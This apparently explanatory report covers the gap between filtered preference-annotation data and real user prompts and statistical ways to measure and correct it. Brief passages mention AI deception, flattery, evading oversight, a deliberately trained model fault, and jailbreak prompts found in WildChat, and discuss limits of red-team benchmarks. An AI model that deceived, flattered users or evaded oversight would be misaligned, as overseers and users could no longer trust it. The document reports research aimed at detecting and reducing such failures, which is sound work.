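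Dubiński and colleagues deliberately trained a fault into their model. A fault of this kind could go unnoticed if a developer filters code out of the corrective data and also leaves it out of the tests. HelpSteer2 excluded code, and the reward model trained on it still judged code well, but nothing in HelpSteer2 taught that model to judge code badly. Leaving an input out is riskier when other training data has already taught the model something harmful about it.

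### Where good behavior spread

In Anthropic's experiments, including reasons in the responses mattered more than how closely the prompts resembled the test. Adding ethical reasoning to responses in test-like scenarios sharply reduced misbehaviour, even though the kinds of scenario stayed the same. A reason can apply in situations that look nothing like the original. For example, if a developer excludes all medical questions, an assistant might still learn caution from questions about electrical repairs, provided the responses explain why a wrong guess is dangerous. Ordinary preference data records which response was preferred but not why, so a model has to infer the reason from many comparisons. Filtering out the unusual ones makes that harder.

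How far trained behaviour carries over also depends on whether the excluded input calls for the same kind of response as the annotated input. An assistant that explains to a user why evading oversight is wrong can apply the same principle to its own conduct. The groups in LENS may have differed in what they needed, so habits learned from one group could be wrong for another. For example, a person who wants only the text of a short message needs a different response from someone who wants a detailed story. Good behaviour toward one group doesn't show whether such differences change how well the training works for another.

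Testing a remedy against several measures may also help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery, while improving scores on several safety tests. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on larger models. The unused test still measured a known failure, so the result shows that a remedy can carry over to different examples of the same problem, but not that it will help with a different problem.

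Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce an OpenAI result in which reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness improved behaviour broadly. They succeeded with the open model GPT-OSS-20B, but the gains were much weaker on other models. They suspect that their synthetic training data was not good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

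## Measuring the gap between annotated prompts and deployed use

Because trained behavior carries over unevenly, a developer needs to know which kinds of prompt its annotated data lacks. It can compare the data with a record of what people actually send, but every available record also leaves out some people and messages.

### Public records of real use

The prompts for several experiments described above came from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of conversations with two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Visitors could use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 without an account, but first had to agree twice to let the researchers publish their chats. The main release contains about 1.04 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024.

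WildChat, a dataset of real user conversations with ChatGPT, includes many messages of the kinds that annotation rules exclude. At least one of two automatic tools flagged 10.46% of user messages as toxic, but both flagged only 3.73%, so what a toxicity filter removes depends heavily on which tool the developer chooses. Zhao and colleagues list as ambiguous the prompt "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975", which is also badly written and doesn't ask anything.

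HelpSteer2 took nearly all its prompts from ShareGPT, and comparing ShareGPT with WildChat suggests a gap between those prompts and deployed use. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, about 38 times the 0.16% it flagged in ShareGPT. That probably overstates the gap for ordinary users. Zhao and colleagues warn that the anonymity of WildChat's chat service may have attracted people who wanted toxic conversations, and that many users probably worked in IT or came from Reddit forums that had linked to the service.

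The other large public record, *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, comes from a website where people could chat with one AI model or compare two. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released a million of its conversations, held with 25 models from April to August 2023. They kept unsafe conversations, about 5% of the total according to a moderation tool. But they tried to remove every conversation that contained personal information, whereas the WildChat team removed only the personal details. A complaint about a named neighbor could therefore stay in WildChat without the name, while the whole conversation was meant to be left out of LMSYS-Chat-1M.

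According to Zheng and colleagues, most of the LMSYS site's users were hobbyists and researchers trying out new models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early.

The two records also differ in what people ask for. Coding made up 6.7% of a sample of English conversations from WildChat, while most questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M concerned coding and software. The two teams classified topics differently, which may explain part of the difference. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, 21.9% of comparisons involve code, which would seem too many compared with WildChat and too few compared with LMSYS-Chat-1M. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for browsing both records, revealed a cluster of requests for image-generator prompts in one and a cluster of chemistry conversations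 in the other.

Researchers often filter these records again before using them. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) sampled 100,000 WildChat conversations after dropping immediate refusals and anything tagged as adversarial, explicit or too ambiguous to categorize, so it can't show how assistants fail in those conversations. For their analysis of topics, Zheng and colleagues dropped prompts shorter than 32 characters, which would exclude a question like "Should I tell her?" Other filtering is hard to avoid. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used only data from before September 2024 because the later months of an expanded WildChat had huge spikes, apparently from activity that wasn't conversation.

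### The laboratories' own usage studies

Both public records consist of chats, so they miss newer uses of AI such as coding agents. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its own agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. For an early report in its Economic Index, which tracks the use of Claude across the economy, the company sampled about a million conversations from seven days and sorted them by occupation. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reports that 37.2% fell under computing and mathematics. A scheme based on occupations has no obvious place for personal questions such as "Should I tell her?" A later report by Anthropic (2026) also covers about a week, in February, so it would miss most seasonal questions, such as those about summer jobs or Christmas dinner.

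OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes a study in which OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard analyzed 1.5 million conversations. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, the study left out business and education accounts, users under 18 and people who had not logged in. OpenAI has since published regular figures on individual accounts, which now run to September 2026. For the figures up to December 2025, it also excluded deleted content and users who had opted out of training. People are presumably more likely to delete conversations about an affair or an illness than about a spreadsheet.

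These studies are much larger than any survey, but they report how common each topic is, not the prompts themselves. An outsider can learn whether health questions are rarer in an annotated dataset than in ChatGPT conversations, but not whether the missing questions were vague or misspelled. The methods that follow require the text of the prompts, so outsiders can use them only with public records, while a developer can use its own logs.

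### Training a classifier to tell prompts apart

Suppose a developer has 10,000 annotated prompts. For the classifier test, it draws 10,000 messages at random from its logs and mixes the two sets. It trains a model on four fifths of the mixture to predict which set each prompt came from, then tests the model on the rest. The usual measure is again AUROC, which is near 0.5 if the model does no better than chance and near 1 if the two sets hardly overlap.

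The developer then reads the logged prompts that the model identified most confidently. Some will stand out for trivial reasons, such as a mark left where a privacy tool deleted a name. A template that one person used hundreds of times can also inflate the result if copies appear in both the training and test sets, so all of a person's messages should go into the same set. After removing such giveaways, the developer retrains the model and reads the top prompts again. With WildChat, the first round might turn up requests for image-generator prompts, and a later one might turn up questions about medication. The developer can also estimate the density ratio from the model's predictions and use it to reweight its data.

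Zhao and colleagues used a related test of how well one dataset covers another. They trained a copy of Llama 2 on each of several datasets and measured how well each copy predicted the prompts in the others. The copy trained on WildChat predicted ShareGPT's prompts better than any copy except the one trained on ShareGPT itself. A developer could train a copy on its annotated prompts and read the logged prompts that this copy predicts worst.

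### MAUVE

MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021 for evaluating machine-written text, reduces the comparison to one number. A language model first converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm sorts the embeddings from both collections into clusters. Let $P$ be the share of logged prompts in each cluster and $Q$ the share of annotated prompts. MAUVE compares both with a series of mixtures:

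$$R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q, \qquad 0<\lambda<1.$$

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R)=\sum_i P_i\log(P_i/R_i)$, which is zero if the shares are identical and grows if $P$ has many prompts in clusters that are rare in $R$. Each value of $\lambda$ gives one point on a curve:

$$\Big(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)}\Big),$$

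where $c$ is a constant, usually 5. MAUVE is the area under this curve. It is 1 if the two collections have the same share of prompts in every cluster, and close to 0 if they have almost no clusters in common.

Both MAUVE and AUROC can miss a rare kind of prompt. The table covers the case where the annotated data has no examples of one kind of prompt but otherwise matches the logs exactly, and where the classifier and the clusters perfectly separate that kind from the rest.

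| Missing kind's share of real use | AUROC | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.505 | 0.999 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| 25% | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Even random samples of WildChat scored only 0.96 in Seegmiller and Preum's tests, so the effect of leaving out a kind of prompt that makes up 1% of use would be too small to distinguish from noise. Yet 1% of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages is 25 million. The classifier test works better here because, even if its AUROC is close to 0.5, the missing prompts should be near the top of the list the developer reads.

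MAUVE's results also depend on what the embeddings capture. If they mostly reflect subject matter, a misspelled question about a pill will land in the same cluster as a well-spelled one, and MAUVE won't detect that the annotated data contains only well-spelled questions. Seegmiller and Preum tried three other measures. The weakest was perplexity, which measures how poorly a trained model predicts new prompts. It barely distinguished real differences between groups from random variation, perhaps because the models were pretrained on so much varied text.

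### Scoring prompts against the rules

Medical researchers often start from a trial's eligibility criteria. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *A Scalable AI Approach for Clinical Trial Cohort Optimization*, define a trial's generalizability score as the percentage of real patients who meet its criteria. Of 94,114 patients with breast cancer, 80.15% met four blood test limits taken from one trial. Loosening two of the limits raised the score to 85.70%. The calculation left out the trial's other criteria, which would have excluded more patients.

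Li, He and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Validity of a a priori Patient-Trial Generalizability Score*, gave each patient a score as well. For patient $i$ and $K$ trials, it is

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e_{ij}\,g_j,$$

where $e_{ij}$ is 1 if the patient meets trial $j$'s criteria and 0 otherwise, and $g_j$ measures how well the trial's criteria cover real patients. The team used four trials of bevacizumab, a cancer drug, whose values of $g_j$ ranged from 0.307 to 0.750. A patient eligible for all four scored 0.547, while one eligible only for the least representative trial scored 0.077.

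Among 2,531 patients who took the drug for colorectal cancer, a score 0.1 higher was associated with about 10% fewer serious adverse events. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the score can predict outcomes. But trials tend to exclude people with heart disease and other serious conditions, who would probably have more serious adverse events on any treatment. The result therefore doesn't show that the trials misjudged the drug's effect on the patients they excluded.

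A similar score for prompts would apply the published rules of several datasets to a log of real messages. The question about the missed pill passes HelpSteer2's rules but fails those of *HelpSteer3-Preference*, and a cooking question in Korean does the reverse. Prompts that no dataset would accept are good candidates for testing. However, software can't check every rule. Li and colleagues could not check 29% of the distinct criteria in their bevacizumab trials against patient records, partly because some depended on a doctor's judgment. Similarly, a program can count a prompt's words but can't reliably predict whether an annotator would have skipped the prompt as unclear. Even a perfect check would miss informal selection, as when hospital patients who met a trial's criteria still differed from its participants.

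### Logging and auditing removals

A developer that records its exclusions as they happen doesn't have to reconstruct them later. An exclusion log has an entry for each prompt, comparison or annotator removed, with the stage and the reason. The log should list every rule the item broke, not just the first, since lifting one rule won't recover an item that also breaks others.

Counts by reason show where the largest losses occur, but the developer needs an audit to find out whether those losses matter. The developer draws a random sample of removed prompts for each reason, generates two responses to each prompt and asks suitable specialists to compare them. Pharmacists could judge the question about the pill, and people who have agreed to read offensive language could judge the tenant's message. Sampling each reason separately ensures that the audit includes enough prompts removed for rare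 reasons.

The table gives an invented example in which a developer collected 100,000 prompts, removed 30,000 and audited 300 of the removed prompts for each reason for removal. Accuracy is how often the reward model prefers the same response as the specialists.

| Group | Prompts | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 70,000 | 80% |
| Removed for bad writing | 20,000 | 78% |
| Removed for profanity | 8,000 | 70% |
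| Removed as medical advice | 2,000 | 60% |

The model is wrong about two in five medical comparisons, but its overall accuracy on everything the developer collected is 78.4%, which makes the effect of the exclusions look small. With 300 medical comparisons, the margin of error on the medical error rate is about 6 percentage points, small enough to show a serious gap. The specialists should also judge some prompts that the developer kept. If pharmacists disagree with the reward model as often on cooking questions as on medical ones, the cause may be how the pharmacists judge rather than the exclusion.

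An audit can't cover everything. Developers can count illegal images but can't share them for annotation, and they have to remove personal details from private messages before anyone reads them. Specialists also need to be able to stop annotating without losing pay, and developers should record how often they stop, since those who stay may judge offensive messages differently from those who leave.

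### Which differences matter

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M with prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two safety benchmarks designed to provoke harmful responses. On both word-based and embedding-based measures, prompts within each benchmark were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The two benchmarks also differed from each other about as much as from real use, so using both would not produce a more realistic test.

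Kaur warns that this comparison covers only ordinary use. An attack benchmark can differ from everyday requests and still resemble what real attackers send, as its designers intend. Testing that resemblance would require a large collection of real attacks, which Kaur says is not publicly available. WildChat contains some, including thousands of uses of seven jailbreak prompts (instructions meant to make a model ignore its safety training), but these are mostly copies of texts that circulated online. The LMSYS queries are also not a pure sample of everyday requests, because many of the site's users were testing the models.

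A benchmark can be useful even when its prompts are very similar. A set of tax questions would resemble one another more than they resembled ordinary traffic, but it could still be a good test of tax advice. The similarity becomes a problem when a developer uses the result to support a claim about all use. Kaur points out that a model that gives no harmful answers on a test could still give them at any rate in deployment, unless something links the two sets of prompts.

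A deeper weakness of all these measures is that they compare prompts without accounting for whether the best response changes. "missd my pill ystrday do i tke 2 now" shares few exact words with a correctly spelled version, but both need the same advice. "I took two of my pills" and "I took twenty of my pills" differ by one word, but only the second is likely to be an emergency. Seegmiller and Preum's results suggest that this matters in practice. Models lost far more often when the type of user changed than when the date did, even though MAUVE rated prompts from different types of user as slightly more alike than prompts from different dates.

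Reward models can also miss small changes in a prompt that alter which response is best. *RMGAP* paired each of four responses with a prompt written to make that response the best one. For example, the best response to a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery was short and formal, while the best response to a request to explain it at a safety workshop for teenagers was casual and detailed. The best of 24 reward models chose the right response out of four 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

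A developer therefore has to measure performance on the excluded kinds of input directly. Similarity scores can help it choose what to test, but a high score is no reason to skip a test. For a serious error, such as recommending a dangerous dose, Kaur's calculations give a rough idea of how many prompts are needed. If a model makes the error on 1% of prompts, a test with 299 independent prompts has a less than 5% chance of missing it. If the model makes the error on 0.1% of prompts, the test needs 2,995.

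Variations on one question don't count as independent prompts. To adjust for this, Kaur divides the number of prompts by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the average number of prompts per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same template. With ten misspelled versions of each question and a correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts are equivalent to about 158 independent ones. A developer would do better to collect more questions from real users than to generate more misspellings of the same ones.

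### Privacy limits on logs

Publication poses the greatest risk to the people whose messages matter most for measuring the gap. A question about a missed pill or a friend's affair may identify the sender even after software has removed every name. Access within a company is also limited. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* states that only authorized personnel may see user content, for a short list of purposes, and that users can opt out of having their content used to improve the models.

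One alternative is to let outsiders ask questions about conversations without reading them. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions study Claude use through Anthropic Insights, an internal tool formerly called Clio. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* explains that a researcher writes a question, such as what the user is trying to do, and Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample. The researcher receives counts and summaries. Researchers could use the same method to estimate how many conversations break each rule in *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

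Such a count would depend on Claude recognizing the excluded inputs, and it may fail to recognize the ones it handles badly. If it mislabels messages in African American English as ambiguous, the count will include too many ambiguous messages and too few in dialect. People who had agreed to share their conversations could check a sample of the labels. The researchers were also not fully independent. According to Anthropic, its team made the final decision on what data to share and asked for some corrections to how the write-ups described its methods, but the findings remained the researchers' own. The company also published the exact outputs the researchers received.

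Researchers can instead pay people to share their chat histories. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini conversations that people had chosen to contribute through a data company. The researchers worked with de-identified text, restricted access to it because it included health and financial matters, and published only aggregate results. Chat histories collected this way give outsiders the text they need for a classifier test, but probably underrepresent people who would not share such conversations even for payment.

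### Documenting exclusions

*Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, is the best-known proposal for documenting datasets. It asks a dataset's creators whether the dataset is a representative sample of a larger set, whether they removed any items, and whether they saved the raw data. But a developer can answer all of these questions in a few sentences without saying how many items they removed for each reason.

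Kaur's proposed template for reporting safety tests is more quantitative. It includes the exact number of trials and harmful results, and the distance between the test prompts and each part of real use, such as ordinary requests and deliberate attacks. The documentation for a preference dataset could report the dataset's distance from real use in the same way. Combined with the exclusion log, this would give readers something close to a clinical trial's participant flow diagram, along with the accuracy found in any audit of the removed prompts.

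Most of this information is easy to publish if the developer has kept a log. Detailed filter rules could help people evade them, and a very small category might identify a person, but a developer can describe the rules in general terms and merge small categories. Saving the excluded prompts securely for an audit takes more resources, but a developer that deletes them can no longer test a model on them, even if it can still report how many it removed. Deletion may still be the right choice for prompts with personal information, and the developer should then state in the documentation that nobody can check what the deleted prompts contained.

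## Reweighting and filling the gap

A developer that knows how its annotated prompts differ from the prompts people send can correct some of the difference by giving underrepresented kinds more weight. Reweighting cannot help with kinds that have no annotated examples, so for those the developer has to collect new judgments or change how the assistant responds.

### Correcting a test score

Suppose a developer tests its reward model on 10,000 annotated comparisons. Annotators skipped many ambiguous prompts and every offensive one, so the test data doesn't match real use.

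| Kind of prompt | Share of annotated data | Share of real use | Weight | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 70% | 0.82 | 90% |
| Ambiguous | 5% | 20% | 4.44 | 60% |
| Offensive | 0% | 10% | None | Unknown |

The unweighted accuracy is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 60% = 88.5%. To correct it, the developer weights each result by the density ratio, which compares how common that kind of prompt is in real use and in the annotated data:

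$$\text{weighted accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the model chose the response people prefer and 0 if it didn't. Without the offensive prompts, real use is 77.8% clear and 22.2% ambiguous, so the weights are 77.8/95 = 0.82 and 22.2/5 = 4.44. The weighted accuracy is 83.3%.

This figure covers only nine tenths of real use. The other tenth is offensive prompts, on which accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so overall accuracy is between 75% and 85%. The original 88.5% is above that range. If the developer assumes that accuracy on offensive prompts is between 50% and 90%, the range narrows to between 80% and 84%, but the test data cannot confirm that assumption.

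Weighting also makes the result less precise, because 500 ambiguous comparisons now determine more than a fifth of the score. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size here is about 6,200, down from the original 10,000. The formula assumes that results vary by the same amount within every kind of prompt. A direct calculation gives a margin of error of 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the unweighted score. That is still small next to the 10-point range left by the offensive prompts, and collecting more clear and ambiguous comparisons would not narrow that range.

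### Estimating the weights

The table assumes that someone has already sorted the prompts by kind. If no one has, the developer can estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish annotated prompts from logged ones. If the training data contains 10,000 of each, 2,500 of the prompts are ambiguous, and 2,000 of those come from the logs. A good classifier therefore gives an ambiguous prompt an 80% chance of being from the logs, which is odds of 4 to 1, so its weight is 4. A clear prompt has odds of 7,000 to 9,500, so its weight is 0.74. These weights have the same ratio as 4.44 and 0.82, so they give the same weighted accuracy.

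The classifier would assign an offensive prompt a probability near 1 of coming from the logs, but the annotated data contains no such prompts to reweight. If the annotated data covered everything in the logs, the weights would average 1 across the annotated prompts. Here they average 0.9 because a tenth of real use has no annotated counterpart. Classifier errors can also shift the average, so a small shortfall is only weak evidence of a gap.

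Another approach is to estimate how common each prompt is in each collection and then divide, but division magnifies mistakes. If a developer estimates that 2.5% of its annotated data is ambiguous when the true share is 5%, the weight on ambiguous prompts doubles. According to *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026), estimating the ratio directly has become the dominant strategy. For collections too different to compare in one step, researchers have also proposed multiplying the ratios between a series of intermediate mixtures.

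Annotation filters may violate assumptions that much of the theory relies on. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes either that the density ratio has an upper limit or that researchers know it exactly. A filter that lets through one in a thousand prompts of a given kind produces a very large ratio, which the developer must estimate from very few examples.

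### Methods from clinical trials

Medical statisticians have the same kind of incomplete data. They know the characteristics of both participants and nonparticipants in a trial, but they may know how the treatments worked only for the participants. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018) explain three ways to estimate the effect for nonparticipants in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*.

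The inverse-odds method gives each participant the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1-p(x_i)}{p(x_i)} \times \frac{1}{e(x_i)},$$

where $p(x_i)$ is the probability that a person with characteristics $x_i$ takes part and $e(x_i)$ is the probability that a participant receives the treatment this person received. Someone with a 20% chance of taking part has a weight of 4 before the adjustment for treatment, like the ambiguous prompt above.

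Researchers can instead train an outcome model to predict participants' results from their characteristics, then apply it to people outside the trial and average the predictions. A developer could similarly train a model to predict how likely the reward model is to be right about a given prompt, then average the predictions over the developer's logs.

A doubly robust estimator combines the two. With $g(x)$ as the predicted chance of being right, the estimate for $m$ logged prompts is

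$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \in \text{logs}} g(x_j) \;+\; \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{annotated}} w_i\,\big(y_i - g(x_i)\big)}{\sum_{i \in \text{annotated}} w_i}.$$

The second term uses the annotated results to correct errors in the predictions. Suppose the outcome model rightly predicts 90% accuracy on clear prompts but wrongly predicts 75% on ambiguous ones. With the offensive prompts left out, its average prediction is 86.7%. The predictions for ambiguous prompts are 15 points too high, and those prompts have 22.2% of the weight, so the correction is −3.3 points and the estimate is again 83.3%. If the predictions were right and the weights wrong, the correction would be zero and the answer would be the same. The method therefore works in large samples if either model is correct.

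Dahabreh and colleagues compared the methods in simulations. The table shows one case, with about 200 trial participants in a group of 2,000 and strong selection on an effect modifier. Bias is the average error over 100,000 runs, and variance measures how much the estimates differ from run to run.

| Method | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Trial result, uncorrected | 0.766 | 0.08 |
| Inverse odds | 0.002 | 4.45 |
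| Inverse odds, divided by the sum of the weights | 0.059 | 1.13 |
| Outcome model | 0.000 | 0.08 |
| Doubly robust, divided by the sum of the weights | 0.000 | 0.15 |

The uncorrected estimate varies little but is biased. Inverse-odds weighting removes nearly all the bias, but its estimates vary so much that a single study could be far off. The outcome model looks best partly because every model in the simulation had the correct form. Dahabreh and colleagues warn that a doubly robust estimate can be worse than one from an outcome model alone if the outcome model is wrong and the weights vary greatly.

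Correction changes little when participants resemble the people who did not take part. Dahabreh and colleagues applied the methods to a heart surgery trial that 780 of 2,099 eligible patients had agreed to join. Among participants, surgery reduced the estimated 10-year risk of death by 3.0 percentage points. For patients who declined, the estimated reduction ranged from 1.3 to 1.9 points, and all the confidence intervals included zero.

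In *Transporting* (Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues, 2025), the populations differed more. A breast cancer trial enrolled patients from 2002 to 2010, and the researchers applied its result to 46,739 women diagnosed between 2018 and 2022. In the trial, 26% of participants were 60 or over, compared with 60% of the later patients. The trial participants' risk of death within six years was 1.3 percentage points higher with one chemotherapy than with the other. The difference rose to 2.4 points with weighting and 2.6 with an outcome model, though every confidence interval included zero.

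Their first weights did not make the two groups match, particularly on age, so they revised the model that produced the weights. A developer can make the same check by comparing the weighted annotated prompts with its logs on features such as length, spelling and subject. But this check can reveal only differences in features the developer measures. The agreement between the two breast cancer estimates is limited in the same way, because both used the same patient characteristics.

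Weighting can also change a study's conclusion. Ling and colleagues review a reanalysis of 10 trials of treatments for drug and alcohol problems, in which the participants differed greatly from ordinary patients. After weighting, three statistically significant results were no longer significant, and two others became significant. Because the participants and patients differed so much, it is hard to tell how many of these changes were corrections and how many came from unstable weights.

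### When positivity fails

When a trial included nobody like some members of the target population, researchers often redefine the target population to exclude those members. Jiang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis Procedure on Generalizing Comparative Effectiveness*, wanted to apply the results of a blood pressure trial to 3,000 patients in a registry. They dropped every patient whose characteristics had no counterpart in the trial, which left 804. Their estimate may be sound for the 804, but it doesn't describe the other 73%. In the worked example, reporting 83.3% for the nine tenths of prompts that annotators covered is a milder version of the same choice.

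When the trial has a few such people, researchers can limit their influence on the estimate. *Estimating the impact of stimulant use on initiation of buprenorphine*, which applies results from two trials to wider populations, trimmed the weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles. Trimming makes the estimate more stable but introduces some bias, which affects the patients whom the trial represented worst.

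Lu and Basu kept the original target population and tested how wrong the result could be. They examined a trial in which people with opioid addiction were more likely to complete treatment on methadone than on buprenorphine. The target population was 166,270 patients in treatment across the United States. About 2% had no counterparts in the trial, which excluded pregnant women and anyone under 18. Another 8% had very few, based on a threshold the researchers set so that the remaining 90% counted as well represented.

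In the well-represented group, methadone raised the completion rate by an estimated 24.9 percentage points. Lu and Basu then supposed that the effect in the other two groups was four times as large in the opposite direction. That is close to the worst possible case, because nearly everyone in those groups would have to complete treatment on buprenorphine and nearly no one on methadone. By their formula, methadone would still raise the overall completion rate by about 12 points.

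The conclusion about the average is therefore very secure, but researchers have to extrapolate to guide the treatment of a pregnant patient. Lu and Basu used data from nonpregnant patients to predict results for pregnant ones, and data from patients aged 18 to 20 to predict results for younger ones. The trial data included only 16 people aged 18 to 20, two of whom received methadone.

### Retraining a reward model with weights

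A developer can use the same weights in training, by minimizing

$$-\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_i w_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,\text{chosen}) - r(x_i,\text{rejected})\big).$$

In the worked example, each ambiguous comparison would count 5.4 times as much as a clear one. Weighting comparisons by prompt corrects only the mix of prompts. If a disagreement filter has distorted the verdicts on ambiguous prompts, weighting those prompts more heavily gives the distorted verdicts more influence in training.

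Large weights can make training unstable, so developers may flatten them by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the ambiguous prompts in the example would have 11% of the total weight instead of 22%, and the effective sample size would rise from about 6,200 to about 9,300. That may be a good compromise in training, but in an evaluation it would overstate the score as 86.7% instead of 83.3%.

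Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrained reward models with weights to solve a related problem. As reinforcement learning changes an assistant, its responses become less like those that annotators compared, and the reward model becomes less accurate. They weighted each old comparison by

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{chosen})\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{chosen})\,\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{rejected})},$$

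where each $\pi$ is the probability that a version of the assistant would write that response. The reward model thus concentrates on responses that the current assistant might give. The method needs no new judgments, and on summarization and chatbot tasks it outperformed both standard RLHF and DPO.

Ackermann and colleagues could calculate these weights exactly, because a developer knows the probabilities its own models assign. Positivity also holds in principle, since a language model gives every possible response some probability. But the weights can be extreme. If the new assistant makes every token 2% more likely in two responses of 200 tokens each, the weight is about 2,800. The method also assumes that the prompts stay the same, so it does not fill the gaps created by annotation exclusion.

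*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) covers both kinds of change. Its limit on the reward model's error depends on the model's error on its training data, multiplied by a factor for how far actual use departs from that data. This factor is the product of one part for the prompts and another for the assistant's responses. An assistant that has changed a lot and also meets unfamiliar prompts could therefore do much worse than either change alone would suggest. The proof requires the training data to cover everything the assistant encounters, so it sets no limit for the offensive prompts in the example.

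*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) offers an alternative to weighting. It adapts a reward model to new responses without new preference labels by making the model's internal representations of old and new data more alike. This sped up RLHF training and improved results on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. The method should work for new prompts if the same qualities make a response good in both the old and new sets. It could do harm if those qualities differ, for example when the clear prompts in one set call for an answer and the ambiguous prompts in the other call for a question.

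### Why weights may fade in large networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights may stop mattering if training continues long enough. In their main experiment, they trained networks to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs, weighting mistakes on one animal up to 256 times as heavily as mistakes on the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often a network answered "dog", but after 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect. The same thing happened when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning.

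Example weights help when a model can't fit all its training data, because they control how it trades off errors on different kinds of example. A large network can learn to classify every training example correctly, which leaves no errors to trade off. It can keep reducing its loss by becoming more confident about every example, and in simple networks the final decision boundary depends only on where the examples lie, not on their weights. A large reward model could similarly memorize all 500 ambiguous comparisons and still be right on only 60% of new ones.

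Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored part of the effect of reweighting, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. This is awkward for a developer because the effect of reweighting depends on a setting unrelated to how common each kind of prompt is.

Later work mostly explains the finding. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained mathematically why the effect fades. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) uses a simplified model of training to explain why weights help before a network has fitted all its data. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) examines retraining only a network's last layer, where the model may have too few parameters to fit all the data and weights can keep their influence.

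Most of this research weights examples by their correct answer, but a developer correcting for exclusion would weight them by the kind of prompt. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small project, also tested weights based on the input. Any benefit appeared early in training and was too slight to support a firm conclusion.

These results don't rule out weighting for reward models. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model for a single pass over the data, when weights have the most effect, and Ackermann and colleagues report gains from using weights to train language models. But they weighted responses, so it is still unclear whether weighting prompts works as well. Weighting an evaluation avoids the problem because it involves no training.

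### Training for the worst plausible mix

A developer may not know what people will send. Distributionally robust training prepares a model for any mix of data within a set distance of the training data:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\rho} \; E_P[\ell(\theta)],$$

where $P_0$ is the training distribution, $\ell$ is the loss and $\rho$ is the allowed distance. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that do best on the worst mix allowed.

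Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, applied this to DPO. One version, KLDPO, gives each pair a weight proportional to

$$\exp\!\big((\ell_i - \bar\ell)/\tau\big),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the pair's loss, $\bar\ell$ is the average loss and $\tau$ controls how strongly the method favors difficult pairs. With $\tau = 0.1$, a pair with a loss of 0.8 counts 20 times as much as one with a loss of 0.5. If a model does badly on ambiguous prompts, KLDPO emphasizes them even if nobody has identified them or counted them in the logs.

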